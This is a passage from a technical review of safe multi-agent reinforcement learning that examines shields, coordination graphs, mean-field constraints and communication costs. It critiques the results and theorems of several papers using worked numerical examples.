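The tests used three agents, with three obstacles in two-dimensional tasks and six in three-dimensional ones. The table compares a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, the same controller with the safety rule, and the full method. "Safe" is the share of agents that never violate a constraint, and "success" is the share that also reach their goals:

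| Task | Goal-seeking only: safe / success | With safety rule: safe / success | Full HMM: safe / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over targets | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Reach assigned targets | 62.4 / 59.9 | 98.8 / 71.0 | 99.7 / 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3 / 33.1 | 96.9 / 48.2 | 99.7 / 85.8 |
| Bicycle-like vehicles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Simplified drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |
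| Realistic drones | 74.2 / 74.2 | 98.6 / 94.9 | 99.9 / 99.2 |

The safety rule alone prevents most violations but often leaves agents stuck. When the agents had to form a line, almost 97% stayed safe, but fewer than half succeeded. The planner raised success to 86% by choosing targets that let them get past one another. It helped much less when each agent had an assigned target.

The planner reduced the share of unsafe agents in the line task from 3.1% to 0.3%, so part of the safety comes from learning to avoid difficult situations. If the theorem's conditions held in these tests, the safety rule would prevent every violation, whatever the planner did. The paper lists four causes of the remaining violations: the controller acts in discrete time steps while the proof assumes continuous time, the controller considers only the nearest neighbours, too many constraints can reach their limits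 at once, and observations contain errors.

Without retraining, HMM stayed almost perfectly safe with up to 21 agents or obstacles in the same area. It is less suitable for tasks such as jointly pushing a package, where each agent's actions affect more than its own motion.

### Shields for regions and for single agents

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions, often used in problems with finitely many states and actions. The designer first finds the set of states from which the group can stay safe forever. At every step, the shield replaces any joint action that would take the group out of this set. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single agent can treat the shield as part of its environment, so it learns to do well with the actions the shield allows. If the shield is correct, it also protects the agents while they are still learning.

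A shield for the whole group has the same scaling problem as a joint policy. The designer can instead divide the group, for example by splitting a warehouse floor into zones and giving each zone its own shield. If a zone has four robots with five actions each, its shield has only 625 joint actions to check.

This approach is weakest at the border between zones. Suppose a robot in zone A and another in zone B both head for the same cell, just inside B. A's shield checks only for collisions within A, and B's shield has no information about the incoming robot, so both shields approve the moves and the robots collide. One solution is for A's shield to request entry and for B's shield to keep the cell free once it has accepted. B's shield must also be able to refuse, so A's shield may only let a robot approach the border if the robot can safely wait there. Each shield's guarantee then depends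 on an assumption about its neighbour, a pattern known as assume-guarantee reasoning.

Each agent can also have its own shield. In Adalat and colleagues' junction example, one car's shield can allow it to go because the other car has committed to waiting, but the two cars are safe only as long as the other car keeps that commitment.

Conflicts can leave a shield with no action to permit, as happened with the middle vehicle and in many of Yang and Yoshida's runs with three short-sighted agents. Agents that see further can recognise such situations earlier, while they still have a safe action available.

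### Coordination graphs

Instead of blocking actions, agents can score them pair by pair and look for the joint action with the best total. A coordination graph shows which agents' scores depend on one another. In their work on such graphs, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues link every agent to every other, so ten agents form 45 pairs. One neural network serves all pairs and has two outputs for each combination of the pair's actions: the expected reward Q_reward and an expected safety score Q_safety, which is negative if collisions are likely. The agents try to maximise

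Σ over pairs [Q_reward + λQ_safety]

where λ is the price of a collision.

The operator can set λ while the system is running, so changing the agents' behaviour doesn't require retraining them. Suppose one action has a reward value of 10 and a safety score of −5, and another has 9 and −1. The agents prefer the first if λ is below 0.25 and the second if it is above.

If each pair chooses separately, the choices can conflict, because an agent can belong to several pairs. Suppose agent 2 shares one junction with agent 1 and another with agent 3. The reward for going is 3 for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 and 1 for agent 3, and the penalty for a crash is 10. Each pair counts half of agent 2's reward, which is 2.5. The pair of agents 1 and 2 would let only agent 1 go, because 3 is more than 2.5. The pair of agents 2 and 3 would let only agent 2 go, because 2.5 is more than 1. Agents 1 and 2 would then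 both go and crash at the junction they share.

Max-Sum, a message-passing algorithm, resolves this. For each action that an agent could take, each of its pairs sends it the best total that the pair can achieve:

message to i about aᵢ = max over aₖ [Q(aᵢ, aₖ) + messages to k about aₖ from k's other pairs]

In the example, agent 2 receives 3 + 1 = 4 for waiting and 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 for going, so it chooses to go. Agents 1 and 3 each receive 4 for going and 5 for waiting, so they choose to wait. These choices form the best joint action, and no agent had to compare all eight combinations.

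Max-Sum is exact when the graph has no loops. If every pair of agents is linked, loops appear with as few as three, and the messages may never converge. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues stop the algorithm after ten rounds and blend each new message with the previous one to dampen oscillations.

### Four sources of error

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues assume separable dynamics and split the error in the learned values into four parts:

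error ≤ β/(1 − γ) + ε_MS/(1 − γ) + O(1/√n) + ε_NN

The structural error β comes from describing the group's value as a sum over pairs. The coordination error ε_MS arises when the agents don't find the best joint action. The third term comes from limited data, where n is the number of samples. ε_NN is the neural network's error. A designer can reduce β by scoring groups of three agents, but this adds loops and makes each table of scores larger.

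The bound is more useful for diagnosis than as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a coordination error of 0.01 can change the values by 1. By the paper's formula, the agents could then lose up to 200 in total reward, even though they can earn at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step.

Another weakness of the safety scores is that they predict how many collisions will follow if the agents later maximise reward alone, although in operation the agents also take λ into account. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that overestimating collisions makes the agents more cautious, but it can also lead them to cause avoidable collisions. Suppose one action causes a collision now and none later, while another is safe now but would lead to two collisions if the agents then maximised reward alone. With equal rewards, the agents choose the first action, even if they would have avoided both later collisions.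 The paper describes a version that avoids this mismatch by taking λ as an input, but doesn't test it.

The convergence theorem also assumes strong duality, which can fail for independent agents with pairwise costs, as the example of two vehicles carrying a load showed.

### Tests with three to ten agents

In the test task, agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. They can pass through one another, so a collision affects only the score. The table shows the share of landmarks covered and the average number of overlapping pairs per time step, over two random seeds:

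| Agents | λ = 0: coverage / overlaps | λ = 1: coverage / overlaps | λ = 10: coverage / overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47.6% / 0.006 | 17.5% / 0.003 | 1.3% / 0.002 |
| 4 | 37.5% / 0.024 | 26.8% / 0.010 | 4.4% / 0.006 |
| 6 | 33.3% / 0.041 | 28.7% / 0.029 | 7.3% / 0.012 |
| 10 | 27.1% / 0.122 | 21.8% / 0.053 | 0.5% / 0.016 |

The paper's main text reports coverage of 70% to 82% for three agents, but coverage in its full results never exceeds 47.6%. The collision penalty does control the balance between coverage and collisions, though even a penalty that stops almost all useful work doesn't reduce collisions to the stated limit of zero.

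With three or four agents, the method clearly beats the alternatives, including MAPPO-Lagrangian. The claim that it does so for all team sizes doesn't hold with ten agents. At λ = 2, the method covered 12.2% of landmarks with 0.034 overlaps per step, while MAPPO-Lagrangian covered 12.6% with 0.025. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because MAPPO-Lagrangian's coverage had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across the two seeds.

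At λ = 1, overlaps rise about sixteenfold from three agents to ten. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of pairs, since the rate per pair stays between 0.0011 and 0.0019. But a rule against all collisions applies to the total, so a constant rate per pair means the group becomes less safe as it grows. The researchers also reduced the agents' radius in larger teams, from 0.08 to about 0.05 with ten agents, which makes overlaps less likely.

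The same λ also gives collisions less weight relative to coverage in a larger team. A collision counts once, but an agent's contribution to coverage counts once for every pair the agent belongs to, which is twice in a team of three and nine times in a team of ten. This probably helps explain why raising λ from 0 to 1 cut coverage by 63% with three agents but by 20% with ten. To give collisions the same relative weight in both teams, the operator of the larger one would have to set λ 4.5 times as high.

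## Treating a very large population as a distribution

A cap on crowding depends only on how many agents are in each place, whereas a rule against collisions depends on the positions of particular pairs. If the agents are identical, the share in each place describes the whole group, such as 42% of vehicles in the city centre and 58% outside. A hundred agents with four possible states each have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, joint states but only 176,851 different lists of counts.

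### One agent that stands for all

Researchers call this description a mean field. Let μ(x) be the share of agents in state x. All agents follow the same policy π(u | x, μ), the probability that an agent in state x takes action u when the shares are μ. An agent's next state may depend on its own state and action, on μ, and on ξ, the share of agents taking each action. In an infinite population, the random luck of individuals cancels out and the shares change predictably:

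ξ(u) = Σₓ μ(x) π(u | x, μ)

μ′(x′) = Σₓ Σᵤ μ(x) π(u | x, μ) P(x′ | x, u, μ, ξ)

For example, suppose 40% of vehicles are in the centre. If a quarter of these leave and a fifth of the others enter, the share in the centre becomes 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42.

The average cost per agent is a weighted sum of the same kind. A joint constraint on total cost therefore becomes a constraint on one representative agent, whose probability of being in each state equals the fraction of the population in that state. The size of this problem doesn't depend on the number of agents.

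Independent random choices are also less of a problem in a large population. If exactly one of two agents should go and each tosses its own coin, they fail half of the time. If half of 10,000 agents should go and each tosses its own coin, between 49% and 51% of them go about 95% of the time. The agents still need a shared coin if they all have to make the same random choice.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control* (2026) distinguishes mean-field control from mean-field games. In mean-field control, a designer looks for the policy that is best for the whole population. In a mean-field game, each agent looks for the policy that is best for itself, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. As *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) explains, one agent's change of policy in such a game doesn't affect the population's distribution. An agent that avoids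 a crowded centre therefore doesn't make it less crowded, so a cap on crowding usually calls for mean-field control.

### Tightening the budget for a finite population

A policy that just meets a constraint in an infinite population can break it in a finite one. Suppose the centre has room for half of all vehicles, the cost is the amount by which the share of vehicles in the centre exceeds one half, and the average cost may be at most 0.03. In an infinite population, each vehicle can enter with probability 0.53, which gives a cost of exactly 0.03. With 100 vehicles, the share in the centre typically varies by about five percentage points. Shares below one half don't offset those above it because the cost can't be negative, so the average cost rises to about 0.038. If the designer instead solves the infinite-population problem with a limit of 0.017, vehicles enter with probability 0.517, and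 the average cost for 100 vehicles is just under 0.03.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, turn this correction into a theorem. Their constraint limits the expected discounted cost per agent. For any policy, they bound the difference between this cost in a population of N agents and in an infinite one by a number G, which is of the order of

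e = (√|X| + √|U|) / √N

where |X| and |U| are the numbers of states and actions that one agent has. With four of each, and leaving out constants, e is 0.4 for 100 agents and 0.04 for 10,000. If rewards, costs and transitions don't depend on the shares of actions, the term √|U| disappears and these numbers halve.

The designer subtracts G from the budget and solves the infinite-population problem. The resulting policy's cost is at most G higher in the finite population, so it stays within the original budget. This part of the theorem needs only the bound on the difference in cost.

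Mondal and colleagues also prove that tightening the budget reduces the reward only slightly. They compare three problems: N agents with the original budget, infinitely many agents with the budget reduced by G, and N agents with the budget reduced by 2G. Any policy feasible in the third problem is feasible in the second, and any policy feasible in the second is feasible in the first. The best reward in the second problem therefore lies between the best rewards in the other two, apart from a small error. If those two rewards are close, the designer loses little by solving the second problem.

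To show that they are close, Mondal and colleagues assume that the best reward is a concave function of the budget, citing the result of Paternain, Chamon and colleagues for a single agent. But their agents choose independently, and in that case the best reward may not be concave. Suppose each ship in a large fleet chooses once between two sides of a channel, with a reward of 1 for going right and 0 for going left. If a share p goes right, the average cost is p + 10p(1 − p), where the second term comes from encounters between ships on opposite sides. With a budget of 1, all ships can go right, for an average reward of 1. With a budget of 0.99, the best average reward is only about 0.1, because independent ships can go right with a probability of at most about 0.1. Any higher probability, including 1, exceeds the budget.

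In this example, even the slightest tightening reduces the reward by about 0.9, however large the fleet is. The theorem's assumptions hold, including room to spare, since the cost is zero if all ships go left. Yet the loss doesn't shrink with 1/√N, as the theorem implies it should. A shared random draw would fix this, because the whole fleet could go right with probability 0.99 and otherwise left, losing only 0.01. Safety isn't affected, but tightening the budget can reduce the reward much more than the theorem implies.

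### How large the correction is

The constants in G are large. Suppose γ is 0.9, an agent's cost per step is at most 1, there are four states, and the agents hardly influence one another. For 10,000 agents, the formula of Mondal and colleagues gives a G of about 3.7, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 10. If the agents don't influence one another at all, their expected cost is the same in a population of any size, so no correction is needed. A designer would probably do better to simulate the finite population and measure the difference.

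The theorem also requires influence between agents to be weak:

γ(1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P)) < 1

L_P measures how strongly an agent's transition probabilities depend on the population's shares, and L_Q measures how strongly its policy depends on them. If γ is 0.9 and the policy doesn't depend on the shares, the theorem requires L_P to be below 0.056. Moving the entire population from one state to another can then shift less than 5.6 percentage points of an agent's next-state probability. With γ = 0.99, the limit is half a percentage point. The theorem therefore doesn't cover serious congestion, where other vehicles largely determine how far a vehicle gets.

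The paper's test also falls outside what the theorem allows. In the test, firms make products with quality levels from 0 to 9 and can invest to improve them, but improvement is harder when average quality is higher. A firm at level 0 that invests is equally likely to end up at any level from 0 to 8 if the average is 0, but stays at level 0 if the average is 9. This change in the average shifts 89 percentage points of probability, while the theorem allows a shift of 5.6 for the test's γ of 0.9.

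Even so, the difference in reward between the finite and infinite populations shrank as the number of firms grew. The cost counted investments, and both populations kept the discounted total below the limit of 5. These results are encouraging evidence that the approximation works beyond the theorem's conditions. They provide less evidence about tightening, because each firm's cost depends only on its own investments and not on the shares that fluctuate in a finite population.

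### Learning the policy

Mondal and colleagues solve the infinite-population problem with a primal-dual method, subtracting 2G from the budget to allow for both learning errors and the finite population. The number of samples the method needs grows as 1/e⁶, so halving the error e takes 64 times as many. The approximation error shrinks as 1/√N, so making learning equally accurate takes a number of samples proportional to N³. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of samples by a million. They believe a newer algorithm could reduce the growth to about 1/e², which would make the number of samples proportional to N, but they leave the proof to later work. The safety guarantee applies to the average cost of all policies produced during training, so individual policies can still exceed the budget.

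A more serious problem is that the learning rule appears to leave out an agent's effect on the population. It uses each action's cost advantage, calculated while the population's shares follow their expected course. In an infinite population, one agent's action doesn't change these shares, so if the cost is crowding in the centre and is the same for every vehicle, every action has a cost advantage of zero. The vehicles then won't learn to stay away, however high the penalty for crowding rises.

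Mondal and colleagues justify the rule by treating the problem as one for a single agent whose state includes μ. But in a Markov decision process the next μ could depend only on the current state and action, whereas here it depends on the whole policy, because every agent follows it. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control* makes the same point about mean-field control in general, where changing the policy alters both the representative agent's behaviour and how the population evolves.

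In the test with firms, each level of quality adds 1 to a firm's own reward, and each level of average quality lowers every firm's reward by 0.5. If all firms improve by one level, each gains only 0.5, but the learning rule counts a gain of 1, so it favours more investment than is best for the group. The rule handles the cost correctly here, because a firm's investments don't affect other firms' costs.

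### Charging agents according to counts

The method of Ling and colleagues is for deciding which agents should change their behaviour when a large group exceeds a limit. It counts how many agents of each type are in each state and take each action. Agents with the same type, state and action are interchangeable, so one charge can apply to all of them. With one type, four states and four actions, 16 charges are enough for a thousand agents or a million.

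Suppose ships pass through a strait divided into zones, each limited to ten ships, and one zone holds 13. The joint cost is three, the number of ships over the limit. Removing a ship from that zone would lower the cost by one, while removing a ship from elsewhere would not change it. Each of the 13 ships should therefore be assigned an individual cost of one, and every other ship a cost of zero.

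Ling and colleagues build their method on fictitious play, in which agents respond to a running estimate of how the others behave. The method combines this with Lagrangian relaxation to assign credit for both the main objective and the constraints (Ling, 2023, in the dissertation *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision making with constraints*). The researchers tested it on maritime traffic management and on routing vehicles through a network, and report that it scaled well, reduced violations and needed far less experience than the best earlier methods.

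Even when the charges are correct, interchangeable agents can't work out from them which agents should move. If each of the 13 ships in a zone with room for ten independently leaves with probability 3/13, ten remain on average, but more than ten remain 39% of the time. To bring the chance of overcrowding below 1%, each ship would have to leave with a probability of about 0.51, and only six or seven would remain on average. The size of the rest of the fleet doesn't affect this calculation. A large total population therefore does little to help meet a constraint on small local groups, unless the ships in each group can agree on who leaves.

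### Constraints on the distribution itself

Mondal and colleagues constrain a discounted total, so a crowded hour can be offset by quiet ones. Jusup and colleagues instead require the distribution of agents to be safe at every step:

h(μₜ) ≥ C for every t

Here h is a safety score, such as the entropy of the distribution, and C is the lowest score allowed. Another example limits how far the distribution may move from one that a regulator has approved.

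Their algorithm, Safe-M³-UCRL, doesn't know in advance how agents move. It learns a model from past episodes, along with an estimate of how wrong the model may be. It then plans with a stricter constraint:

h(predicted μₜ) ≥ C + L_h · Dₜ

Dₜ is an upper limit on the distance between the predicted and the true distribution, measured by how far agents would have to move on average to turn one into the other. L_h is the most that h can change per unit of this distance. If L_h is 2 and Dₜ is 0.05, the plan needs an extra margin of 0.1. As the model improves, Dₜ and the margin both shrink. This margin protects against an imperfect model, whereas Mondal and colleagues tighten a budget because the real population is finite.

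To find a policy, the algorithm maximises reward plus a multiple of the logarithm of the remaining margin, much like the method of Jordan and Kamgarpour. For the reward, it assumes the most favourable movements consistent with the data, which encourages exploration. It trains by tracing how a policy change alters the whole distribution at later steps, so it accounts for crowding in a way that the rule of Mondal and colleagues doesn't.

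The guarantee holds with high probability both during and after learning. It requires a safe starting distribution, reliable estimates of the model's error and at least one policy that meets the stricter constraint. It also requires a finite L_h, which entropy doesn't have for arbitrary distributions. For example, if agents bunch into alternate millimetre-wide strips, each moves less than a millimetre but the entropy falls substantially. The model assumes random noise in the agents' movements, which helps by smoothing out such patterns.

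The first test was a swarm moving around a ring, where some positions gave higher rewards than others. Jusup and colleagues required the swarm's distribution to have at least 95% of the maximum entropy. Over ten runs, learning was erratic at first, but after 50 episodes all policies approached the solution for known dynamics. The distribution stayed safe throughout execution, but it did not under policies that were only penalized for overcrowding.

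The second test used vehicle data from Shenzhen in 2016. A central controller repositioned idle vehicles every 15 minutes during three evening peak hours, with one day per episode. The reward measured how closely the vehicles matched demand. The demand distribution had 67% of the maximum entropy, while the constraint required the vehicle distribution to have at least 85%. The policy stabilized by the 80th day and met the constraint at every step by sending more vehicles to residential areas in the northwest and northeast. Without the constraint, the vehicles matched demand well but violated the entropy requirement.

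The main results assume infinitely many vehicles. Jusup and colleagues also tested the policy on finite fleets and report that it can control millions of vehicles in real time.

An entropy limit gives any particular district only a weak guarantee of service, although Jusup and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing access. In a city with 100 equal districts, a fleet spread evenly over 51 of them reaches 85% of the maximum entropy, while the other 49 have no vehicles. An operator who must serve every district needs to set a minimum share of the fleet for each one. These minimums are also constraints on the distribution, so the same framework can express them.

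### What an average hides

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents each have a cost of 1 at every step and the others have none. The average cost per agent is 0.01, so the population meets a budget of 0.01 even though those 100 agents are never safe. Jusup and colleagues state that their method protects the system as a whole, because tracking individual agents becomes intractable in a large population.

The average doesn't show whether the same agents are harmed at every step. If a different 1% of agents is harmed at each step, every agent has a cost of about 10 over 1,000 steps. If the same 100 agents are always harmed, each of them has a cost of 1,000. The share of agents in each state can be identical in both cases, because it doesn't record how individual agents got there.

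Designers can recover part of this information by adding an agent's past harm to its state, much as Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget. The population distribution then includes the share of agents with more than five units of harm, and the designer can cap that share. Recording harm at 11 levels multiplies the number of states by 11 and the √|X| term in the error by about 3.3.

This still doesn't protect against rare harm. To keep the expected number of harmed agents below one, their share must be below 1/N, but the approximation error e shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. As the population grows, the average therefore becomes more accurate, but the number of harmed agents that the error could hide increases. With four states and four actions, and again ignoring constants, that number is N × e = 4√N, which is 40 agents out of 100 and 400 out of 10,000.

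Collisions are especially hard to detect from a distribution. Suppose that at each step, 1,000 drones each choose one of a million cells at random. Their distribution is as even as possible, but on average about 0.5 pairs share a cell at each step, and at least one pair does so in about 39% of steps. A density limit can reduce how often drones meet, but each drone still needs a rule for avoiding its neighbours.

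### Mixed populations and uneven contact

Real populations contain different kinds of agents. If there are only a few kinds, the designer can make an agent's type part of its state. With K types, the term √|X| in the error grows by a factor of √K. If every agent is its own type, K equals N and the error no longer shrinks as the population grows. Mondal and colleagues cite their earlier work on mixed populations, but that work covers rewards without constraints.

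Under a common budget, all the harm can also fall on a small type of agent. If 1% of vehicles are wheelchair taxis and only they get stuck, the fleet's average still looks excellent. A separate constraint for each type prevents this, but an average over 100 wheelchair taxis fluctuates more than one over the whole fleet of 10,000, so their budget needs a much larger correction than the fleet's. *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ties fairness to the identity of individual agents instead of a single score for the group.

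The mean-field model also assumes that agents affect one another only through the shares for the whole population. If 10% of a city's residents are infected, the model gives everyone in the same state the same risk. But if the infected people all live in one district, their neighbours face a far higher risk than people elsewhere. The designer can add the district to the state, but with 100 equal districts this multiplies √|X| by ten, and each district contains only a hundredth of the population. According to *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods for networked agents can keep individual identities and use the links between agents, while mean-field models describe interactions through distributions.

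Shared shocks, like a heatwave that raises every building's demand at once, also keep individual luck from cancelling out. If there is a 1% chance at each step that a storm imposes a cost of 1 on every agent, the expected average cost is again 0.01, but the actual average at each step is either 0 or 1, however many agents there are. Mondal and colleagues rule out such shocks by assuming that the agents' next states are independent given the current states and actions.

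## What communication and computation cost as the population grows

Training a population of learning agents takes computing time and data, meaning trials to learn from. The agents may also have to exchange messages while they learn, and again at every step in operation. Centralised training needs every agent's data, which is easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on real vehicles, though the agents may then need no messages in operation. Price consensus doesn't need every agent's data for training, but the agents have to exchange messages in operation.

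### Growth rates and largest tests

The table shows how communication and computation grow with the number of agents N. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) train the SS-MARL method on three agents and then run it with many more.

| Method | Training computation | Data | Messages in training | Messages per step in operation | Largest test |
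|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price consensus | Constant if the number of agent types is fixed | Constant | None | One number per link and round | 1,000 |
| Updates in turn (MACPO) | N updates per round, plus a central critic | Roughly N times as much if all share one cost | Everyone's data | None | 8 |
| κ-hop estimates | Proportional to N, exponential in neighbourhood size for tables | Exponential in neighbourhood size for tables | Within κ hops | Within κ hops | 20 |
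| Corrected proposals (DeCOM) | Grows with the central critic | No known rate | Everyone's data | One proposal per neighbour | 500 |
| Coordination graph | One network, but about N²/2 pairs | Pooled across pairs | Everyone's positions | About 10N² | 10 |
| Learned barriers (GCBF+) | Constant (8 agents) | Constant | Data of 8 agents | Neighbours' states, if not sensed directly | 1,024 |
| Graph policy (SS-MARL) | Constant (3 agents) | Constant | Data of 3 agents | A few per neighbour | 96 |
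| Mean field | Constant | Up to N³ for matching accuracy | None | Population shares, to every agent | Infinite model and finite fleets |

The tests involve different tasks and constraints, so the last column doesn't rank the methods. The 1,000 buildings shared a limit on average power use. The 1,024 agents had to avoid collisions, which is much harder, and the 20 pistons had constraints on their own entropy.

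Amaya-Corredor and colleagues compare their 1,000 agents with maxima of 5 to 20 in earlier constrained methods. DeCOM trains a central critic and ran with 500 vehicles, which contradicts Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' claim that central critics limit other approaches to a few dozen agents. Their stronger argument is that an ordinary central critic must be retrained whenever the group changes size, because it takes everyone's states and actions as a fixed-size input. They timed all agents on one laptop, so the linear growth in running time measures the total work. The time per building need not grow if every building has its own processor.

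With coordination graphs, the number of networks to train stays constant as the population grows, but the number of messages grows quickly. If every pair of agents is linked and Max-Sum runs for ten rounds, ten agents exchange 900 messages per time step and a thousand agents exchange about ten million. Each message contains one value for every possible action. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest linking fewer pairs, which would require knowing in advance which pairs can be left out.

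Decentralised training does not necessarily save messages. Dai and colleagues point out that existing decentralised algorithms assume access to the global state. If each of a thousand agents has to send its state to all the others, every step requires 999,000 deliveries. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026) reduces the number of communication rounds during learning, but its constraints are on communication, not safety.

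### A small neighbourhood can be a large table

For methods that use κ-hop neighbourhoods, the shape of the network matters more than the size of the population. A neighbourhood contains 2κ + 1 agents on a line and 2κ² + 2κ + 1 on a square grid, including the agent at its centre. With κ = 3, that is 7 agents on the line and 25 on the grid.

Suppose each agent has 10 possible state-action pairs. A table of expected costs then has 10⁷ entries for a neighbourhood on the line and 10²⁵ on the grid. A simulator that could try a million combinations per second would take ten seconds to try each one once on the line and about 300 billion years on the grid. A neural network can generalise from far fewer trials, but the accuracy then depends on how well it generalises, which no theorem about truncation covers.

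Widening the neighbourhood reduces the truncation error but increases communication and computation. If influence halves with each hop, bringing the error down to 1% takes seven hops, which cover 15 agents on the line but 113 on the grid.

Larger neighbourhoods also increase communication delay. Where radios reach only direct neighbours, information from three hops away takes three successive transmissions to arrive. The agents either wait for it at every step or act on data several steps old. Ying and colleagues treat κ as a communication radius within which agents exchange information freely, so their analysis doesn't include this delay.

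### The shape of the network

*Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) describes the simplest design as one central node that collects data from every agent and returns a result. The number of messages grows linearly with the number of agents, N, but the central node can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole network fails. If every agent instead communicates with every other agent, the network doesn't depend on a central node, but the number of messages grows quadratically. A thousand agents would exchange 2,000 messages per round in the first design and 999,000 in the second.

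A ring, where each agent talks to two neighbours, also needs only 2,000 messages per round and has no centre. The drawback is speed, because news from one side takes 500 rounds to reach the other. The usual measure of this is the spectral gap, the share of the most persistent disagreement that one round of averaging removes. With the averaging rule of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, the spectral gap of a ring is

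1 − ρ = β(1 − cos(2π/N))

where β is the averaging step size and ρ is the factor in their bound on disagreement between prices. With their β of 0.01, a round removes 0.38% of this disagreement among 7 agents but only 0.00002% among 1,000. The most persistent pattern is one where prices are high on one side of the ring and low on the other. It takes 184 rounds to halve with 7 agents and about 3.5 million with 1,000.

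With their price step of 0.01 and one averaging round per correction, the bound on disagreement is 2.6σ for 7 agents on a ring and about 51,000σ for 1,000, where σ measures how much the agents' use differs. The guarantee is therefore about 19,000 times weaker, even if σ stays the same. Restoring it through extra averaging would take about 19,000 rounds, or 38 million messages, per time step. Making the price step 19,000 times smaller would also restore it in theory, but prices would then hardly respond to a heatwave. Raising β to 0.5 tightens the bound by a factor of 50 and adds no communication or computation.

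Amaya-Corredor and colleagues don't state which network linked the 1,000 agents in their largest test. The seven buildings in the main tests formed two weakly connected groups, not a ring. The largest test shows that prices can agree among 1,000 agents, but not that they would on every connected network. Even on a ring, prices might agree quickly if high-demand buildings were spread evenly, because each building's neighbours would then be a fair sample of the whole. The bound must also cover the case where all high-demand buildings are on one side.

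Some networks scale better than a ring. According to *Distributed and Stochastic Optimization Methods with Gradient Compression and Local Steps* (2021), the inverse of the spectral gap grows as N² on a ring and as N on a torus, a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. It stays constant when every agent is connected to every other. On a torus of 32 × 32 agents, the bound on disagreement is about 39 times weaker than for a ring of seven, compared with 19,000 times weaker for a ring of similar size to the torus, and each agent has only four neighbours. *Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with $O(1)$ Consensus Rate* (2022) describes sparse networks whose averaging speed doesn't fall with size. These suit buildings with internet connections better than drones, whose radios have limited range.

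A star, with one hub linked to everyone, also scores well on this measure. *Distributed Detection* (2014) finds that it scales well, while the ring scales badly. But the averaging rule of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues weights agents by their number of neighbours, so in a star the hub counts as much as all the others together. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 agents, the hub uses one unit less than its equal share. The common price then stops rising only when the other 999 use an average of one unit more than their shares, which puts the group 998 units over budget. Weights that preserve the plain average would prevent this, but an outer agent can then give the hub's price a weight of only about 1/999, so averaging becomes slow again.

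The spectral gap describes the worst case, which matters for a safety limit, but it can be a poor guide to ordinary performance. *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi, 2023) reports that the gap doesn't predict how well decentralised deep learning works in practice.

### Messages only when danger is near

Agents can also send fewer messages by communicating only when they predict a safety risk. In Co2PO, which Patel and Truong published in February 2026, each agent uses its own observation to predict the probability that it will incur a cost above 0.1 within the next few steps. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message to a blackboard that all agents can read. The threshold rises when agents write more often than a target rate of 5% and falls when they write less often.

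A message contains four items:

- a summary of the agent's state
- a learned description of what it intends to do
- a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether it will yield
- the predicted probability of danger

Before acting, each agent reads up to three messages from the agents whose state summaries are most similar to its own. Training uses central critics, a penalty on the common cost, and a small penalty for writing messages.

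The four robot tasks with a speed limit used two to six agents and a cost budget of 25. Co2PO's best reward within the budget averaged 1,709, which was 7% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,593. Its final cost of 12.3 was higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's but within the budget.

Co2PO was much less safe than MAPPO-Lagrangian during training. It needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to meet the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 16,000. Co2PO's cost peaked at five to six times the budget in the detailed results, and a summary table gives an even higher peak. Patel and Truong accept these early violations in exchange for faster learning. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because Co2PO started with a penalty weight of 0.1 and MAPPO-Lagrangian with 0.78.

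The researchers then removed parts of the method in two of these tasks, with three random seeds each. The table gives the best reward within the budget:

| Version | Two agents (HalfCheetah) | Four agents (Ant) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Every agent always writes | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training signal for predicting danger | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, for comparison | 1,904 | 1,374 |

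Without the blackboard, Co2PO did about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the messages probably account for the 7%. With four agents, constant writing was worse than no messages, and Patel and Truong suggest that the extra messages add noise to what the agents read. The version without a training signal for danger also ended above the budget in the four-agent task, with a cost of 28.2.

There is little evidence that the messages prevent violations. In those two tasks, the version without a blackboard also finished within the budget. Patel and Truong also tested three navigation tasks. In the easiest, every method had a final cost of zero, so that task can't show an improvement in safety. In the two harder ones, every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode, and Co2PO's final costs were 79 and 71.

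Patel and Truong acknowledge that they haven't tested larger groups. At a write rate of 5%, a thousand agents would post only about 50 messages per step, but every message would have to reach every agent. Choosing three of them by similarity could then become a problem, because the method measures similarity by the angle between two state summaries. If these were plain coordinates, an agent 1 metre east of the origin would match one 100 metres east perfectly and one 1 metre north not at all. The threshold also rises when many agents write at once, so it could stop agents from writing during a long emergency.

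### From three agents to 96 without retraining

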